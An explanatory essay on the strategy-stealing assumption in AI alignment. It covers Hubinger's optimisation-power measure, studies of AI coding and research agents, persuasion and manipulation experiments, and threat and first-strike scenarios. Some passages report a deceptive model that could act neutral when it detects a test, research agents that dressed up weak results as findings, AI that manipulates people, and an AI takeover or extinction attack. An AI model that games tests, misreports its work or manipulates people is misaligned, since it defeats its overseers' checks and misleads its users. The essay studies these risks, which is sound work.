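An AI can sincerely try to do whatever its user asks and still be much better at some of those things than at others. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, proposed a way to measure the difference. He started from Yudkowsky's definition of optimisation power, which measures how hard it would be to do as well by chance. If one in eight randomly drawn actions is at least as good as the one an agent took, the agent's action has 3 bits of optimisation power, because halving the set of possible actions three times leaves an eighth of it.

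Hubinger used an imaginary device called a quantilizer to score a whole AI system instead of a single action. The quantilizer ranks the possible actions by how well they serve an aim, then picks one at random from the top fraction *q*. With *q* = 0.1, it picks from the top 10%, roughly like drawing ten actions at random and keeping the best.

Now take a model *M* and an aim *U*, and let *q*\* be the fraction at which the quantilizer does as well as *M* at achieving *U*. The model's optimisation power for that aim is:

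opt<sub>*U*</sub>(*M*) = −log<sub>2</sub> *q*\*

Hubinger defined *q*\* as the smallest fraction at which the quantilizer does at least as well as the model. This must be a slip, since a quantilizer with a smaller fraction would normally do better. The definition works if *q*\* is the largest such fraction.

The score also depends on how likely the random draw is to produce each action. Hubinger suggested a universal prior, which gives more weight to policies that a short computer program can describe. Under that prior, an aim that only a complicated policy can achieve takes more optimisation power.

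A training procedure takes an aim and produces a model that pursues it. Let *Y* be the set of aims that people might actually want to give their AI. Hubinger called a procedure, *train*, compatible with strategy stealing if this standard deviation is small:

stdev { opt<sub>*U*</sub>(*train*(*U*)) : *U* in *Y* }

The procedure should produce about equally powerful optimisers for every aim in the set, though they don't have to be equally successful. Curing a rare disease may be much harder than winning at draughts, but a model can still be in the top millionth at both.

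The comparison doesn't work for aims that are too easy to satisfy completely. If one policy in a thousand keeps a lamp switched on all day, no system can score more than about 10 bits on that aim. Hubinger therefore suggested restricting *Y* to aims for which picking from a smaller top fraction always gives a better result.

### Making money and leaving the world in good shape

Suppose a user wants to make money and leave the world in good shape. System A makes money as well as a random policy from the best billionth, which is a score of about 30 bits. It improves the world only as well as a random policy from the best millionth, or about 20 bits. System B also scores 30 bits for making money but scores 40 for improving the world. Each system's two scores have a standard deviation of 5 bits, so the systems look equally uneven.

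A commenter pointed out that these raw scores can mislead, and Hubinger agreed. If a policy includes a description of its aim, a more complicated aim makes the policy longer, and the universal prior treats longer policies as rarer. The same planning method therefore scores more bits when someone gives it a more complicated aim, although it has not become any better at planning. To correct for this, one can subtract the length of the aim's description from the score. Say that it takes 5 bits to describe making money and 15 to describe a world in good shape. (All these figures are invented, and real descriptions would be far longer.)

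| System | Make money | Leave the world in good shape | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, before correction | 30 bits | 20 bits | 5 bits |
| A, after correction | 25 bits | 5 bits | 10 bits |
| B, before correction | 30 bits | 40 bits | 5 bits |
| B, after correction | 25 bits | 25 bits | 0 bits |

After the correction, system B treats both aims equally and system A favours money even more than it seemed to.

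A low standard deviation is not enough by itself, because a system that is useless for every aim has a standard deviation of zero. People need their AI to be powerful as well as even-handed. The definition makes the idea precise, but no one can use it to test a real model, because the universal prior is not computable and so the scores can't be calculated.

Commenters also disagreed about a system with one aim written into its code. One thought such a system should not count as compatible with strategy stealing, even if engineers could easily replace the aim. Another suggested measuring how hard a system is to redirect separately from how powerful it is once redirected.

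### Value-neutral methods

Hubinger had earlier proposed a similar measure of whether a method of optimisation is value-neutral, meaning that it serves different aims about equally well. For each aim *y*, it compares the value *V*<sub>*y*</sub> that someone with that aim could expect from using the method, *f*, with what they could expect if the AI did nothing:

neutrality(*f*, *Y*) = stdev { *V*<sub>*y*</sub>(*f*(*y*)) − *V*<sub>*y*</sub>(doing nothing) : *y* in *Y* }

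A small result from the formula means that everyone gains about the same amount. Hubinger adapted the formula from a measure of an AI's side effects. One commenter noticed that the formula gives odd results if some aims are impossible. For example, no method can help people who want perpetual motion machines, so even a perfectly fair method would seem to favour people who want paperclips.

Hubinger hoped to separate an AI's method from its aim and check each one. This might help with plans that people cannot evaluate, such as the purchase of a salt mine by Clara's AI. If the AI could show that its method for choosing investments was value-neutral, it might not have to justify each purchase to her.

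The hope depends on separating the two parts, and one critic did not expect anyone to do this cleanly. The critic also doubted that a method could be neutral regardless of the environment in which the AI uses it. Another commenter worried that a deceptive model might produce neutral-looking results whenever it detected a test. Hubinger answered that the test should examine the algorithm inside the model rather than its output, but accepted that a model that plans ahead might still cheat.

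### An AI aligned with Google's chief executive

Hubinger illustrated the danger with a hypothetical AI that tries to do whatever Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google, tells it to. Pichai wants Google to make money, but presumably he also wants his family to be safe, other people to be happy and the world to be in a good state. The AI is much better at making money than at achieving his other aims.

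Pichai might give the AI a lot of power because it earns so much, without realising that his other values will lose out in the long run. Or he might see the problem and go ahead anyway, because Google's competitors are using similar systems. In both cases the AI does what he asks. Christiano had described this kind of future, in which easily specified values win out, as "going out with a whimper".

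One commenter asked why people couldn't just tell such an AI not to push too hard on the aims it understands until it understands the others. This would be a good solution if Pichai had no competitors, since he would lose little by waiting. But an AI that holds back on profit loses ground to competing AIs that don't, so the instruction becomes another alignment tax.

### Two meanings of strategy stealing

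In his post, Christiano asked whether people can match the other agents in the world. Hubinger mostly asked whether a single AI system would favour some aims over others if many people with different values each had a copy. After Wei Dai noticed, Hubinger admitted that he had been switching between the two questions.

The answers can differ. Suppose one company's AI is far ahead of every other system and people have no unaligned rivals to match. The AI may still neglect whatever its users find hard to specify. Or suppose an AI serves all human aims equally well but works at half the speed of an unaligned AI. It passes Hubinger's test, but its users lose the competition.

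Hubinger expected the two questions to have much the same answer in practice, because developers would find it easier to copy an existing AI than to design a new one. If nearly every agent relies on copies of the same system, any bias in that system gives some agents an advantage over others. His question therefore matters most when the leading AI systems are very similar or when there is only one.

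### Work that is easy to check and work that is not

Hubinger assumed that current training methods produce AI that is better at easily measured aims. Developers can reward a model automatically for passing a test, but they need slow and expensive human judgement to reward it for good taste.

*Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), by METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, compares automated tests with human review of AI-written fixes for known problems in open-source software. Four people who maintain the software reviewed 296 AI-written fixes without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them. They would have turned down roughly half of the fixes that passed the tests, sometimes because the code was badly written and sometimes because it broke something else or failed to solve the problem.

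Human reviewers are inconsistent, so METR also showed them human-written fixes that the projects had already accepted. The reviewers accepted only 68% of these, so METR counted 68% as a perfect score. After this adjustment, the AI models' success rate was still about 24 percentage points lower with the reviewers than with the automatic tests. METR's earlier *Research Update* (2025), a study of 18 tasks, also found that AI agents often wrote code that worked but was hard to use without changes.

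METR did not conclude that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. The models had only one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human programmer can usually revise, and METR thought better instructions might remove many of the faults. The newest model in the study dates from 2025. There is also only weak evidence that the gap between test scores and acceptance rates is widening. Test scores rose 9.6 percentage points a year faster than acceptance rates, but the difference falls to 4.1 points, well within the margin of error, if one counts only models that were the best available at release.

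Automatic tests can be too strict as well as too lenient. OpenAI warns that programmers often write tests to confirm one particular change, so the tests may reject a correct solution that works differently. METR checked a small sample and found wrongly rejected fixes for only one of 27 problems.

The contrast is sharper in research, where there may be no test to pass. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents ran on Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 in model credit, and further credit for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results.

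The agents did all the engineering without human help but made little progress on the questions. The two papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents tested their ideas on small or artificial datasets and presented the weak negative results as findings. They gave up their most ambitious goals within ten hours and finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent. By contrast, Kirgis and colleagues cite several studies in which agents beat human experts at improving a fixed score, such as the efficiency of a small language model.

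Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written the work, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. Repeating one experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave similar results, so the failure was probably not specific to one model, but developers have since released stronger models.

Both studies support Hubinger's claim that AI is better at work with a clear measure of success, but they do not directly show that people would lose to an unaligned AI. If models lack the judgement to do original research, an unaligned AI lacks it too, so the weakness gives it no advantage. People are at a disadvantage only if the weakness hinders their aims more than the unaligned AI's. For example, an AI that wants the largest possible bank balance can learn from the balance every day, while someone who wants the world to be in good shape in fifty years has no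 comparable feedback to give their AI.

The research experiment also suggests that recognising good work is only part of the difficulty. The agents asked other AI systems to review their drafts. The reviews never recommended acceptance, and they identified many of the faults that the human experts later found. The agents responded by adding caveats to their papers instead of redesigning the experiments, so better checking alone would not have been enough in this case.

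### Institutions with agendas of their own

An institution can also push the world in a direction that none of its members would choose, and institutions are more effective when they have a clear target. A company can dismiss managers who miss a profit target, but a charity that wants children to grow up wise can't tell as easily which managers are failing.

Christiano feared that society might end up pursuing what he called generalisations of short-term metrics, such as ever-higher profits over centuries, because large groups work much better when they pursue goals like these. A company with that goal could invest as patiently as any other and still not produce what people want. He was less worried about the short-term metrics themselves. A company that cares only about this quarter's profit will eventually lose to one that invests, so that problem tends to correct itself over a very long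 time.

In 2019, Christiano thought that institutions were considerably weaker than people in the sense that matters for strategy stealing, and would probably remain so over the medium term. He said he would worry more about institutions if AI alignment were not an issue, and he was somewhat optimistic that the same general principles would help align both institutions and AI.

Institutions are weak partly because they have to work through people, and AI may change that. For example, a hospital may earn more by performing more operations, but surgeons can refuse to perform unnecessary ones, and patients can go elsewhere. If AI systems perform the surgery and an insurer's AI chooses the hospital, both restraints weaken, even if every system follows its instructions.

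In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argued that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they depend on people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. As AI replaces people in these roles, institutions can prosper while serving human interests less. The changes also reinforce one another, because companies that no longer need many workers can use their wealth to influence the laws that might have restrained them. People could lose control in this way even if no AI plans to take it.

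One possible reply is that people would still have votes and property, and that aligned AI could warn them early if an institution started to work against them and help them change the rules. But a warning may not be enough if each person does better by going along. An honest AI might tell a shareholder that a company's plans are bad for humanity, and that selling the shares would change only the shareholder's income. The shareholders would have to act together to stop the plans.

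Another reply is that someone must still give the AI systems their instructions. If every system in a company is aligned with its directors, the directors keep control even if everyone else loses it. On this view, the likely result is a small group with enormous power rather than institutions that nobody controls. The strategy-stealing assumption might still hold for the directors, but that would do little to help everyone else. Even the directors might have less control than it seems, since those who sacrifice profit for other aims risk losing their jobs or their company's place in the market.

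Christiano's judgement about institutions becomes less convincing as AI replaces the human workers they depend on. Intent alignment alone wouldn't fix this, because an AI that faithfully serves a manager will also serve the targets the manager has to meet. If AI is better at meeting measurable targets than at anything else, the institutions that rely on such targets will benefit most.

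## Human survival, persuasion and changing values as weak points

Even an AI that served every human aim equally well would have a weakness that an unaligned AI lacks, because its aim refers to living people. A rival can change what it does by killing those people or changing what they want. An AI whose aim is to make paperclips keeps that aim whatever happens to anyone's opinions. Four of the eleven failures on Christiano's list come from this difference.

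### Why an aligned AI needs its users alive

"Do what Clara wants" can be a short instruction because Clara can supply whatever it leaves out. If her AI doesn't know whether she would rather keep her salt mine or sell it, it can ask her. Once she is dead, the AI needs a full description of her values, including what she would have come to think after years of reflection, and nobody has written one. It could rely on its own model of her, but she could no longer correct the model's mistakes. Christiano's 2012 proposal had a similar problem, because it would have replaced a living person with a mathematical description of one.

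Damage that seems to hit everyone can favour an unaligned AI. Ruined farmland or unbreathable air would kill people but do little harm to machines. Suppose that people and an unaligned AI each control half of the world's factories, and an epidemic kills everyone without damaging any buildings. People's AI systems still control half of the factories, but nobody is left to decide what to use them for. Copying the attack would be useless, because a second epidemic would not hurt the AI either. Even without attacking, the AI could threaten to do so when bargaining.

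People who want an empty universe, for instance because they think it would end suffering, benefit from the same weakness, since their plan doesn't require anyone to survive. Christiano agreed in the comments that they would have an advantage.

However, machines are fragile too, because they need electricity, cooling, spare parts and new chips, which people currently supply. An AI that killed everyone today would soon stop running. This dependence protects people only temporarily, because it will shrink as robots take over maintenance and manufacturing. Attacking infrastructure would be a poor human equivalent of a plague, even though people survived without a power grid for most of history. People's own AI systems use the same grid and chip factories, and billions of people now depend on this infrastructure for food and medicine.

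Aligned AI can respond by developing vaccines, air filters and shelters. These defences may work, but they require resources that an unaligned AI can use for growth.

### Storing people and reviving them later

As a last resort, people could go into some form of storage and have their AI revive them when the danger has passed, though Christiano doubted they would need to.

People are much easier to protect in storage. Keeping eight billion people safe from every possible pathogen means guarding the whole planet's air, water and food, whereas a vault might be a few sealed rooms. People could also build several vaults. If each of five vaults had an independent 10% chance of failing over a century, the chance of losing all five would be 1 in 100,000. The true risk would be higher, because an intelligent attacker would look for one way to destroy them all.

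A bigger problem is that people in storage cannot deliberate, notice mistakes or press an off-switch. Their AI would have to compete on its own, perhaps for centuries, and then wake them and hand everything over. The plan also depends on reviving preserved adults, which nobody can yet do.

Storage looks better as insurance, with some volunteers in vaults while everyone else carries on with their lives. An attacker could not then end humanity's claim to its resources by killing the people outside. That would remove one reason to attack, but it would not protect the people outside if an attack came anyway.

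### Changing people's minds instead of killing them

Suppose a rival can't outbid Clara for the salt mine, so it spends six months persuading her that owning mines is immoral. She tells her AI to sell, and the rival buys the mine cheaply. Clara's AI was trying to do what she wanted throughout, so it remained aligned by Christiano's definition.

Manipulation may be more dangerous than murder, as Christiano suspected, because it is harder to notice. After being manipulated, Clara is still alive, says she is fine, and will defend her new opinion if anyone questions it. Her AI might refuse to sell because it predicts that she would regret the sale after more reflection. But it would then be overruling her present wishes, the same problem as when she reached for the off-switch.

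Isolation is a more thorough defence. Clara's AI could block the rival's messages and keep her away from anyone who might repeat them. If this worked, the rival could not change her values however persuasive it became, and her AI would not have to work out which of the rival's arguments were honest.

But Clara would also lose good arguments, news, and contact with people who might show her she was wrong. Whoever controlled the barrier would have great power over her opinions. She couldn't easily vote, run a company or negotiate from behind it. If she were isolated with a group of friends, they could still manipulate one another.

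Isolation doesn't address Christiano's other worry, that some values spread more easily than others even if nobody targets Clara. For example, two movements might each start with 1,000 members. One asks people to keep humanity's options open until everyone has had time to think, while the other offers a simple and exciting answer to every moral question. If the cautious movement grows by 10% a year and the exciting one by 30%, after ten years the first will have about 2,600 members and the second about 13,800.

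The cautious movement could copy its rival's advertising, budget and organisation, but it couldn't copy the message without giving up its own aim. Its members may keep their values and still lose influence, because other people's support is one of the resources they are competing for. This matters even before powerful AI exists, because as long as governments and companies depend on people, winning people over is one of the main ways to gain power.

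### How persuasive AI is now

The best comparison of AI with skilled human persuaders is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI trying to persuade them, and rated it again. The researchers compared each shift with the effect of chatting with an AI about a neutral subject.

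| Human persuaders | Shift they achieved | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |

The 56 debaters included four world champions. They chose the topics themselves, had about eight hours of paid preparation, and earned more if they persuaded more. Most later spent another eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have said in their place. The coaching did not significantly improve their results.

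The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it can deliver. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human speed and length, it only tied with the coached debaters.

In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, canvassers with fundraising experience raised the average donation by 6.6 pence, and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

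The results on accuracy are more worrying, because they suggest that people may not notice when an AI misleads them. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted its persuasive effect better than the number of accurate ones. The share of claims that were false had almost no relation to whether people felt their partner had made things up. Christiano's hourly scores are supposed to detect tampering with a person's values, so they could not rely on unaided judgement like this.

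The effects mostly faded, however. When the researchers asked 2,782 people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders no longer had a detectable effect. In the donation experiment, neither effect was detectable after about four and a half months. So one conversation, typically lasting 14 minutes, does not permanently change most people's views on policy, let alone their basic values. The participants were paid volunteers who had agreed to talk to strangers. The experiments did not test what happens when someone talks every day for years to an AI they trust.

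Persuasive AI does not break the strategy-stealing assumption if everyone can use it equally well. If Clara's rival has a superhuman persuader, Clara might have one too. The assumption fails if persuasion works better for the rival's aims than for hers.

### Whether the truth has an advantage

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI makes true beliefs easier to spread than false ones. People might hope that it does, since true beliefs have more evidence behind them. Each of the 3,996 American participants described a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then talked to an AI that argued either for it or against it. In a separate check, 91% of the theories were rated false.

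In the first experiment, with a version of GPT-4o that had almost no safeguards, arguing for the theory raised belief by 13.6 points out of 100 and arguing against it lowered belief by 12.1. The difference was not statistically significant. The standard version of GPT-4o gave similar results. When the AI argued against the theory, 16% of people moved at least 40 points, compared with 7% when it argued in favour. But the people the AI argued into the theory rated its arguments as better, and their trust in AI rose more.

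Costello and colleagues then told the AI to use only accurate arguments. Its effect when promoting a conspiracy theory fell by about two-thirds, to 4.6 points, while its effect when arguing against one was still 11 points. An unaligned AI would not obey such a rule, so the more relevant comparison is between an honest AI opposing a false theory and a dishonest one promoting it. The honest AI moved people 11 points and the dishonest ones 12 to 14. These figures come from separate experiments, but they suggest that people can nearly match a dishonest rival without lying if the facts are on their side.

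This is much less helpful when the dispute is about values. A persuader that wants Clara to care less about future generations doesn't have to say anything false. It can describe the needs of people alive today, accurately and at length, and leave out the needs of people born later.

### Whether warnings and AI help protect people

The simplest protection against persuasion by AI is to tell people when they are talking to an AI. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a policy. Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points without any notice and by 13.1 points with a prominent label identifying the chatbot as AI. The label followed the approach of an EU rule that took effect in August 2026. Nearly everyone had already realised that they were talking to an AI, so the label added little.

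A third group also saw the chatbot's actual instructions, including the one to hide its purpose, and their support rose by only 6.3 points. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr acknowledge that such a notice depends on the honesty of whoever runs the chatbot. Clara's rival would not provide one, but her own AI might if it could work out what the rival was trying to do.

A general warning may help people resist AI persuasion even if they don't know which side the AI will take. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, gave some people a short warning that AI can follow instructions to persuade and may present only one side. Some of them also learned which side the AI would take. Across two experiments with 3,208 Americans, the warnings cut the AI's effect on political opinions by about 48%. Telling people the AI's side as well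 made no detectable difference. The work has not yet been peer reviewed.

The warnings did not significantly reduce people's trust in AI generally, but they may have made people resist good arguments as well as bad ones. Orchinik and Rand say that future work should look for ways to make people more discerning rather than just more sceptical. This matters for deliberation because someone who never changes their mind is safe from manipulation but can't correct their mistakes.

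Some evidence suggests that a second AI can help people resist manipulation by a chatbot. In *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026), 150 people planned a trip and researched a work presentation with a chatbot that sometimes tried to steer them, for example through flattery or by favouring a brand. When a separate AI monitored the conversation and warned people as soon as it detected manipulation, they followed the chatbot's slanted recommendations 53.7% of the time, compared with 71.7% without help. Three other designs, which taught people about manipulation beforehand, made them write a response, or did both, had no significant effect.

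The warnings worked even though they didn't make people better at spotting manipulation. Across the whole experiment, 80% of participants never flagged a manipulative message. If people can resist manipulation only when an AI points it out, they depend on that AI to be honest, and a dishonest one could steer them by choosing when to warn them. Each group had only about 30 people, so the result needs to be replicated.

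Costello and colleagues tested whether people could be corrected after an AI had misled them. A second conversation, in which an AI rebutted the false claims, reduced belief in the theory by 19.2 points, to below its starting level. The test was easy for the defending AI because it had access to what the first AI had said, it spoke to people immediately afterwards, and they learned that the first AI had misled them. A capable rival would adapt its methods to get around the defence, but the manipulative AI did not do so in either study.

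### Using AI to strengthen human judgement

A more ambitious defence would study manipulation before rivals use it. In *Let’s use AI to harden human defenses against AI manipulation*, Tom Davidson (2023) compared this to finding and repairing weaknesses in software. He had set out the method in a 2022 draft with the same title:

1. In a secure setting, train an AI to convince people of statements that the researchers already know to be true or false. It may manipulate them if that works.
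2. Have another AI study the conversations and describe the manipulative techniques in terms that people can understand and check.
3. Train simpler AI systems to recognise those techniques.
4. Use these detectors to warn people during conversations and to train other AI systems not to manipulate.

Researchers would repeat the process for each new generation of AI and never release the manipulative versions. Ideally, the detectors would then be able to recognize new techniques before any AI used them on the public.

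The aim is to encourage what Davidson calls asymmetric persuasion, which works much better for truths than for falsehoods. A clear proof, for example, is hard to write for a false statement. Flattery is symmetric, because it works about as well whether or not the flatterer is right. If people could learn to trust only asymmetric methods, a dishonest rival would lose much of its advantage. (Christiano uses "asymmetric persuasion" for a different idea, that some values spread more easily than others.)

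Davidson didn't expect the method to work for superintelligent AI, which might use techniques that no human could understand. The detectors would miss some kinds of manipulation, such as a chatbot that never says anything good about a group it wants to undermine. The research would also produce a list of ways to manipulate people, which might leak before anyone had built defences. One commenter compared the research to experiments that make viruses more dangerous, and could think of hardly anyone he would trust with the results.

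Wei Dai asked whether the method would work for philosophical topics, where there is no agreed list of true and false statements to train on. This is a serious objection because people need the protection most while they are deciding what to value. Researchers can check whether an AI misled someone about the height of a mountain, but they have no agreed answer to check against when the question is how much animals matter. The detectors might still recognise a technique learned from factual disputes, such as using one word in two senses, but nobody could measure how often they were right.

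Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024), by Lukas Finnveden, proposes that developers publish how their AI decides what to say, and that independent evaluators test whether people answer questions about a subject better or worse after discussing related topics with it. It also suggests laws against paying a developer to make its AI favour someone, and against an AI systematically telling different audiences contradictory things.

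Finnveden also wanted experiments on which arguments lead people to the truth. Forecasting is useful here because researchers can eventually check the answers. They could ask people to predict something a few months away, give some of them an honest AI adviser and others one that subtly tries to mislead them, and compare how accurate the two groups are. They could then apply what they learn to questions about the distant future, where they can't check the answers.

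He noted that it is easier to measure whether an AI has persuaded someone than whether it has persuaded them of something true. Ordinary training may therefore improve persuasion faster than honesty, just as it favours profit over leaving the world in good shape. Finnveden mentioned an earlier test in which AI models seemed significantly better at persuading people of true things, but later experiments by Costello and colleagues give little reason to rely on that advantage.

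For moral questions, Finnveden suggested that AI could help people picture the consequences of a principle, predict which ways of deliberating would go badly, and trace disagreements to the facts behind them. This partly answers Dai. An AI can't prove to Clara that she should care about animals, but it can correct a mistaken belief about how farms treat them, and researchers can check whether the correction is accurate.

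The tools may become cheap to develop. Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* predicts that, as AI automates research, anyone willing to use enough computing power will be able to build strong versions quickly. A majority with most of the world's computers would be in a good position to do this, provided it decided the tools were worth paying for before it needed them.

### When later generations want different things

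People's values also change when nobody is attacking them. Christiano's example is a sixteenth-century noble who might have left his heirs land, money and firm instructions to serve his church and king. Their descendants might now use the fortune to campaign for a secular republic, keeping the family's influence but not the noble's values. If each generation kept 90% of what the previous one cared about, only 12% would remain after twenty generations, or roughly 500 years. An unaligned AI that kept the same goal would avoid this loss.

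Christiano worried about this much less than about other kinds of value drift, partly because people today benefit from the freedom to reject the noble's instructions, so they have some reason to give their successors the same freedom. Later people may also be wiser, and the noble might have come to agree with his descendants if he had seen everything they learned about religion and government. Finally, the noble had to leave his land to someone because he was going to die, but people with advanced technology might live as long as they liked and pass on control only when they chose to.

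These are fairly good reasons for accepting ordinary drift in values between parents and children, but not for accepting changes that an AI causes in pursuit of its own aims.

Reciprocity depends on each generation doing for the next what an earlier one did for it. A rival that talks Clara out of her values is competing with her now, not succeeding her. Her grandparents let her parents disagree with them, but that doesn't oblige her to give the rival a share of her influence.

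The argument from wisdom depends on why people changed their minds. Over centuries, bad ideas have time to fail and critics have time to point out the failures. An AI could change millions of minds in a few years, and current evidence suggests that it can do so about as easily with false claims as with true ones. AI could also make people wiser, by the methods Finnveden describes, so an AI's role in changing people's minds does not by itself show whether the change was for the better.

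Longer lives could make this kind of drift worse. Someone who lives for a thousand years never has to hand over to an heir, but persuaders have much longer to change that person's values.

Asking people afterwards whether they approve of how they have changed would not settle the matter either, since the participants whom Costello's AI misled trusted AI more afterwards. It would be safer to ask people beforehand which influences they are willing to accept, and to have others who haven't been exposed to the same persuasion check whether those limits held. The sixteenth-century noble would probably have agreed to let his grandchildren read and argue, even if he would have hated their conclusions, but he is much less likely to have agreed to let a rival family choose their tutors.

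## Threats, first strikes and unequal coordination

A rival that cannot outgrow people or change their minds may still gain by endangering what everyone wants. Taylor's theorem does not cover this case, because it applies to unit-sum games, in which the players divide a fixed total. In the real world, war can shrink the total and cooperation can enlarge it. Failures 7, 8 and 9 on Christiano's list depend on the total not being fixed, and so does a later objection that one surprise attack could decide the competition.

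Destruction alone does not reduce people's share of what remains. Wei Dai described a race in which two players each own half of one galaxy and can burn some of it to compete for a second. Each player's share of the second galaxy equals its share of the resources burned. If both play as well as they can, each burns half of what it owns and they split the second galaxy equally. Each finishes with three quarters of a galaxy when it could have had a whole one, but the players are still equal. A player usually comes out ahead only if it minds the destruction less than its opponent does.

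### A threat that the majority cannot copy

In Christiano's example, 99% of agents want X and 1% want Y. The Y-agents threaten to destroy the world unless they get half of it. If the X-agents believe the threat, they may well agree, since half is better than nothing.

The X-agents have no equivalent threat because they have far more to lose. Suppose the Y-agents would otherwise get 1% of the future. Demanding half raises their expected share as long as the chance of ruin is below 98%. The X-agents could gain only the last 1% by making a similar threat, so it would raise their expected share only if the chance of ruin were below 1%.

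It doesn't help the X-agents to split into 99 groups of the Y-agents' size, as they did in the argument from Taylor's theorem. Each group already likes what the other 98 will do with their resources, so nobody would believe it was willing to destroy all of that to get a larger share for itself.

The X-agents could announce that they never give in to threats. If the Y-agents believed this, they would gain nothing by making threats. But the Y-agents could announce first that they always carry out their threats, and each side would then be waiting for the other to back down. Game theorists call this Chicken, after a game in which two drivers speed towards each other and each can swerve or go straight. The EA Foundation, a charity, uses a version with the following payoffs.

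| | Other driver swerves | Other driver goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| **You swerve** | 0 | −1 |
| **You go straight** | 1 | −10 |

With these payoffs, going straight is worthwhile only if the other driver is more than 90% likely to swerve. A driver who counted a crash as only −2 would go straight if the chance were above 50%. This driver needs much weaker evidence to go straight, and a sensible opponent will swerve if they know this.

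Agents could agree in advance to make failed negotiations less destructive. They might bargain as they otherwise would but, if the talks failed, simulate the war and accept the result instead of fighting. Or an agent could build a successor that cared slightly more about some invented goal, so that enemies would threaten that goal instead of anything valuable. Both methods might save the world from destruction, but they aim to leave each side's concessions unchanged, so the Y-agents could still get their half.

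A threat of this kind might also take very few resources. Some physicists think empty space could collapse into a state of lower energy, and the collapse would spread at nearly the speed of light. If anyone found a way to trigger this "vacuum decay", an agent with one laboratory could threaten everybody. People might have to police every settled part of the universe to prevent such a threat.

### Wei Dai's button game

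Dai invented a game to show how a cautious player can lose to a less cautious one even if nobody destroys anything. At most one of the two players, A and B, can win. A values its own win at 3 and B's win at 2, while B values its own win at 3 and A's win at 0. If both lose, both get 0.

A moves first and has three choices. It can pass, surrender and let B win, or press a button that gives it a 60% chance of winning and otherwise makes both players lose. If A passes, B gets the same three choices. If both pass, each has a 50% chance of winning.

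The way to solve the game is to start with B's turn.

| Turn | Choice | A can expect | B can expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| B's turn, if A passed | Press | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| | Pass | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| | Surrender | 3 | 0 |
| A's turn | Press | 1.8 | 0 |
| | Pass, after which B presses | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| | Surrender | 2 | 3 |

B would press the button, because 1.8 is more than 1.5. A can foresee this, so it expects only 1.2 if it passes. A would get 1.8 by pressing the button and 2 by surrendering, so it surrenders, and B wins without pressing the button.

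A has the same button as B and can use it first, but copying B's plan would leave A worse off than giving up. Better negotiation would not help, because B already has its best possible result and any outcome better for A would be worse for B.

A's disadvantage does not depend on who moves first. If B went first, A would pass on its own turn, because an even chance of winning is worth 2.5 to it. B would then get 1.5 by passing and 1.8 by pressing, so it would press. A could expect only 1.2, which is less than it would get by surrendering before the game began, and there would be a 40% chance that both lost.

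A is vulnerable because it cares about how B does. If A valued B's win at less than 1.8, it would press the button instead of surrendering, and B would be certain to get nothing. An AI company that would rather see a competitor win than risk a catastrophe is in A's position, and a competitor that knows this can exploit it.

Dai chose the numbers to produce this result, so the game shows that the problem is possible but not how common it is. Another participant in the discussion thought the problem would be rare once people had almost completely solved alignment, because the competition would then be close to unit-sum for anyone who cares mainly about resources in the distant future, with a few exceptions such as vacuum decay. Dai answered that the possibility of a large war is enough to break the unit-sum condition, because one side can threaten war and the other can't. Both could be right,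 since nearly all of the future's resources might survive while threats still determined who got them.

### Agents that do not mind the risk

Some agents would go ahead with a dangerous plan even if there were nobody to threaten. Suppose an engineered microbe would double the output of every mine but had a 10% chance of making the air unbreathable. A human mining company that released it would be risking extinction. A paperclip-making AI that can run its own factories could double its metal supply with little risk to its goal, because it doesn't need breathable air.

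Christiano doubted that this kind of recklessness would matter much, because he thought humanity was far easier to wipe out on purpose than by mistake. He said he could easily be wrong, but if he is right, people should worry more about anyone who wants a world without humans.

His reason concerns how the world might end, but recklessness also affects who gains influence if the world survives. If the microbe turns out to be harmless, the AI has doubled its metal and the cautious company has fallen behind. Similarly, an AI developer that skips a long safety test and is lucky enough to avoid harm gets ahead of developers that run the test.

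Small risks also add up when many agents take them repeatedly. If ten groups each run a 0.1% risk of destroying the world every year, the chance that the world survives a century is only about 37%. Any cautious group that started taking the same risks to keep up would lower that chance further. So a majority that cares about survival has to stop the reckless groups, or at least reduce the disadvantage of caution until those groups have little to gain by abandoning it.

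### Winning with a first strike

An attacker might not have to outgrow its rivals. One commenter on Christiano's post argued that, with current technology, a group with a powerful AI and even 0.25% of the world's resources would have a high chance of destroying humanity if it tried. The group would hide from the people who control everything else until it could launch an attack that nobody could block. The 0.25% figure is a guess.

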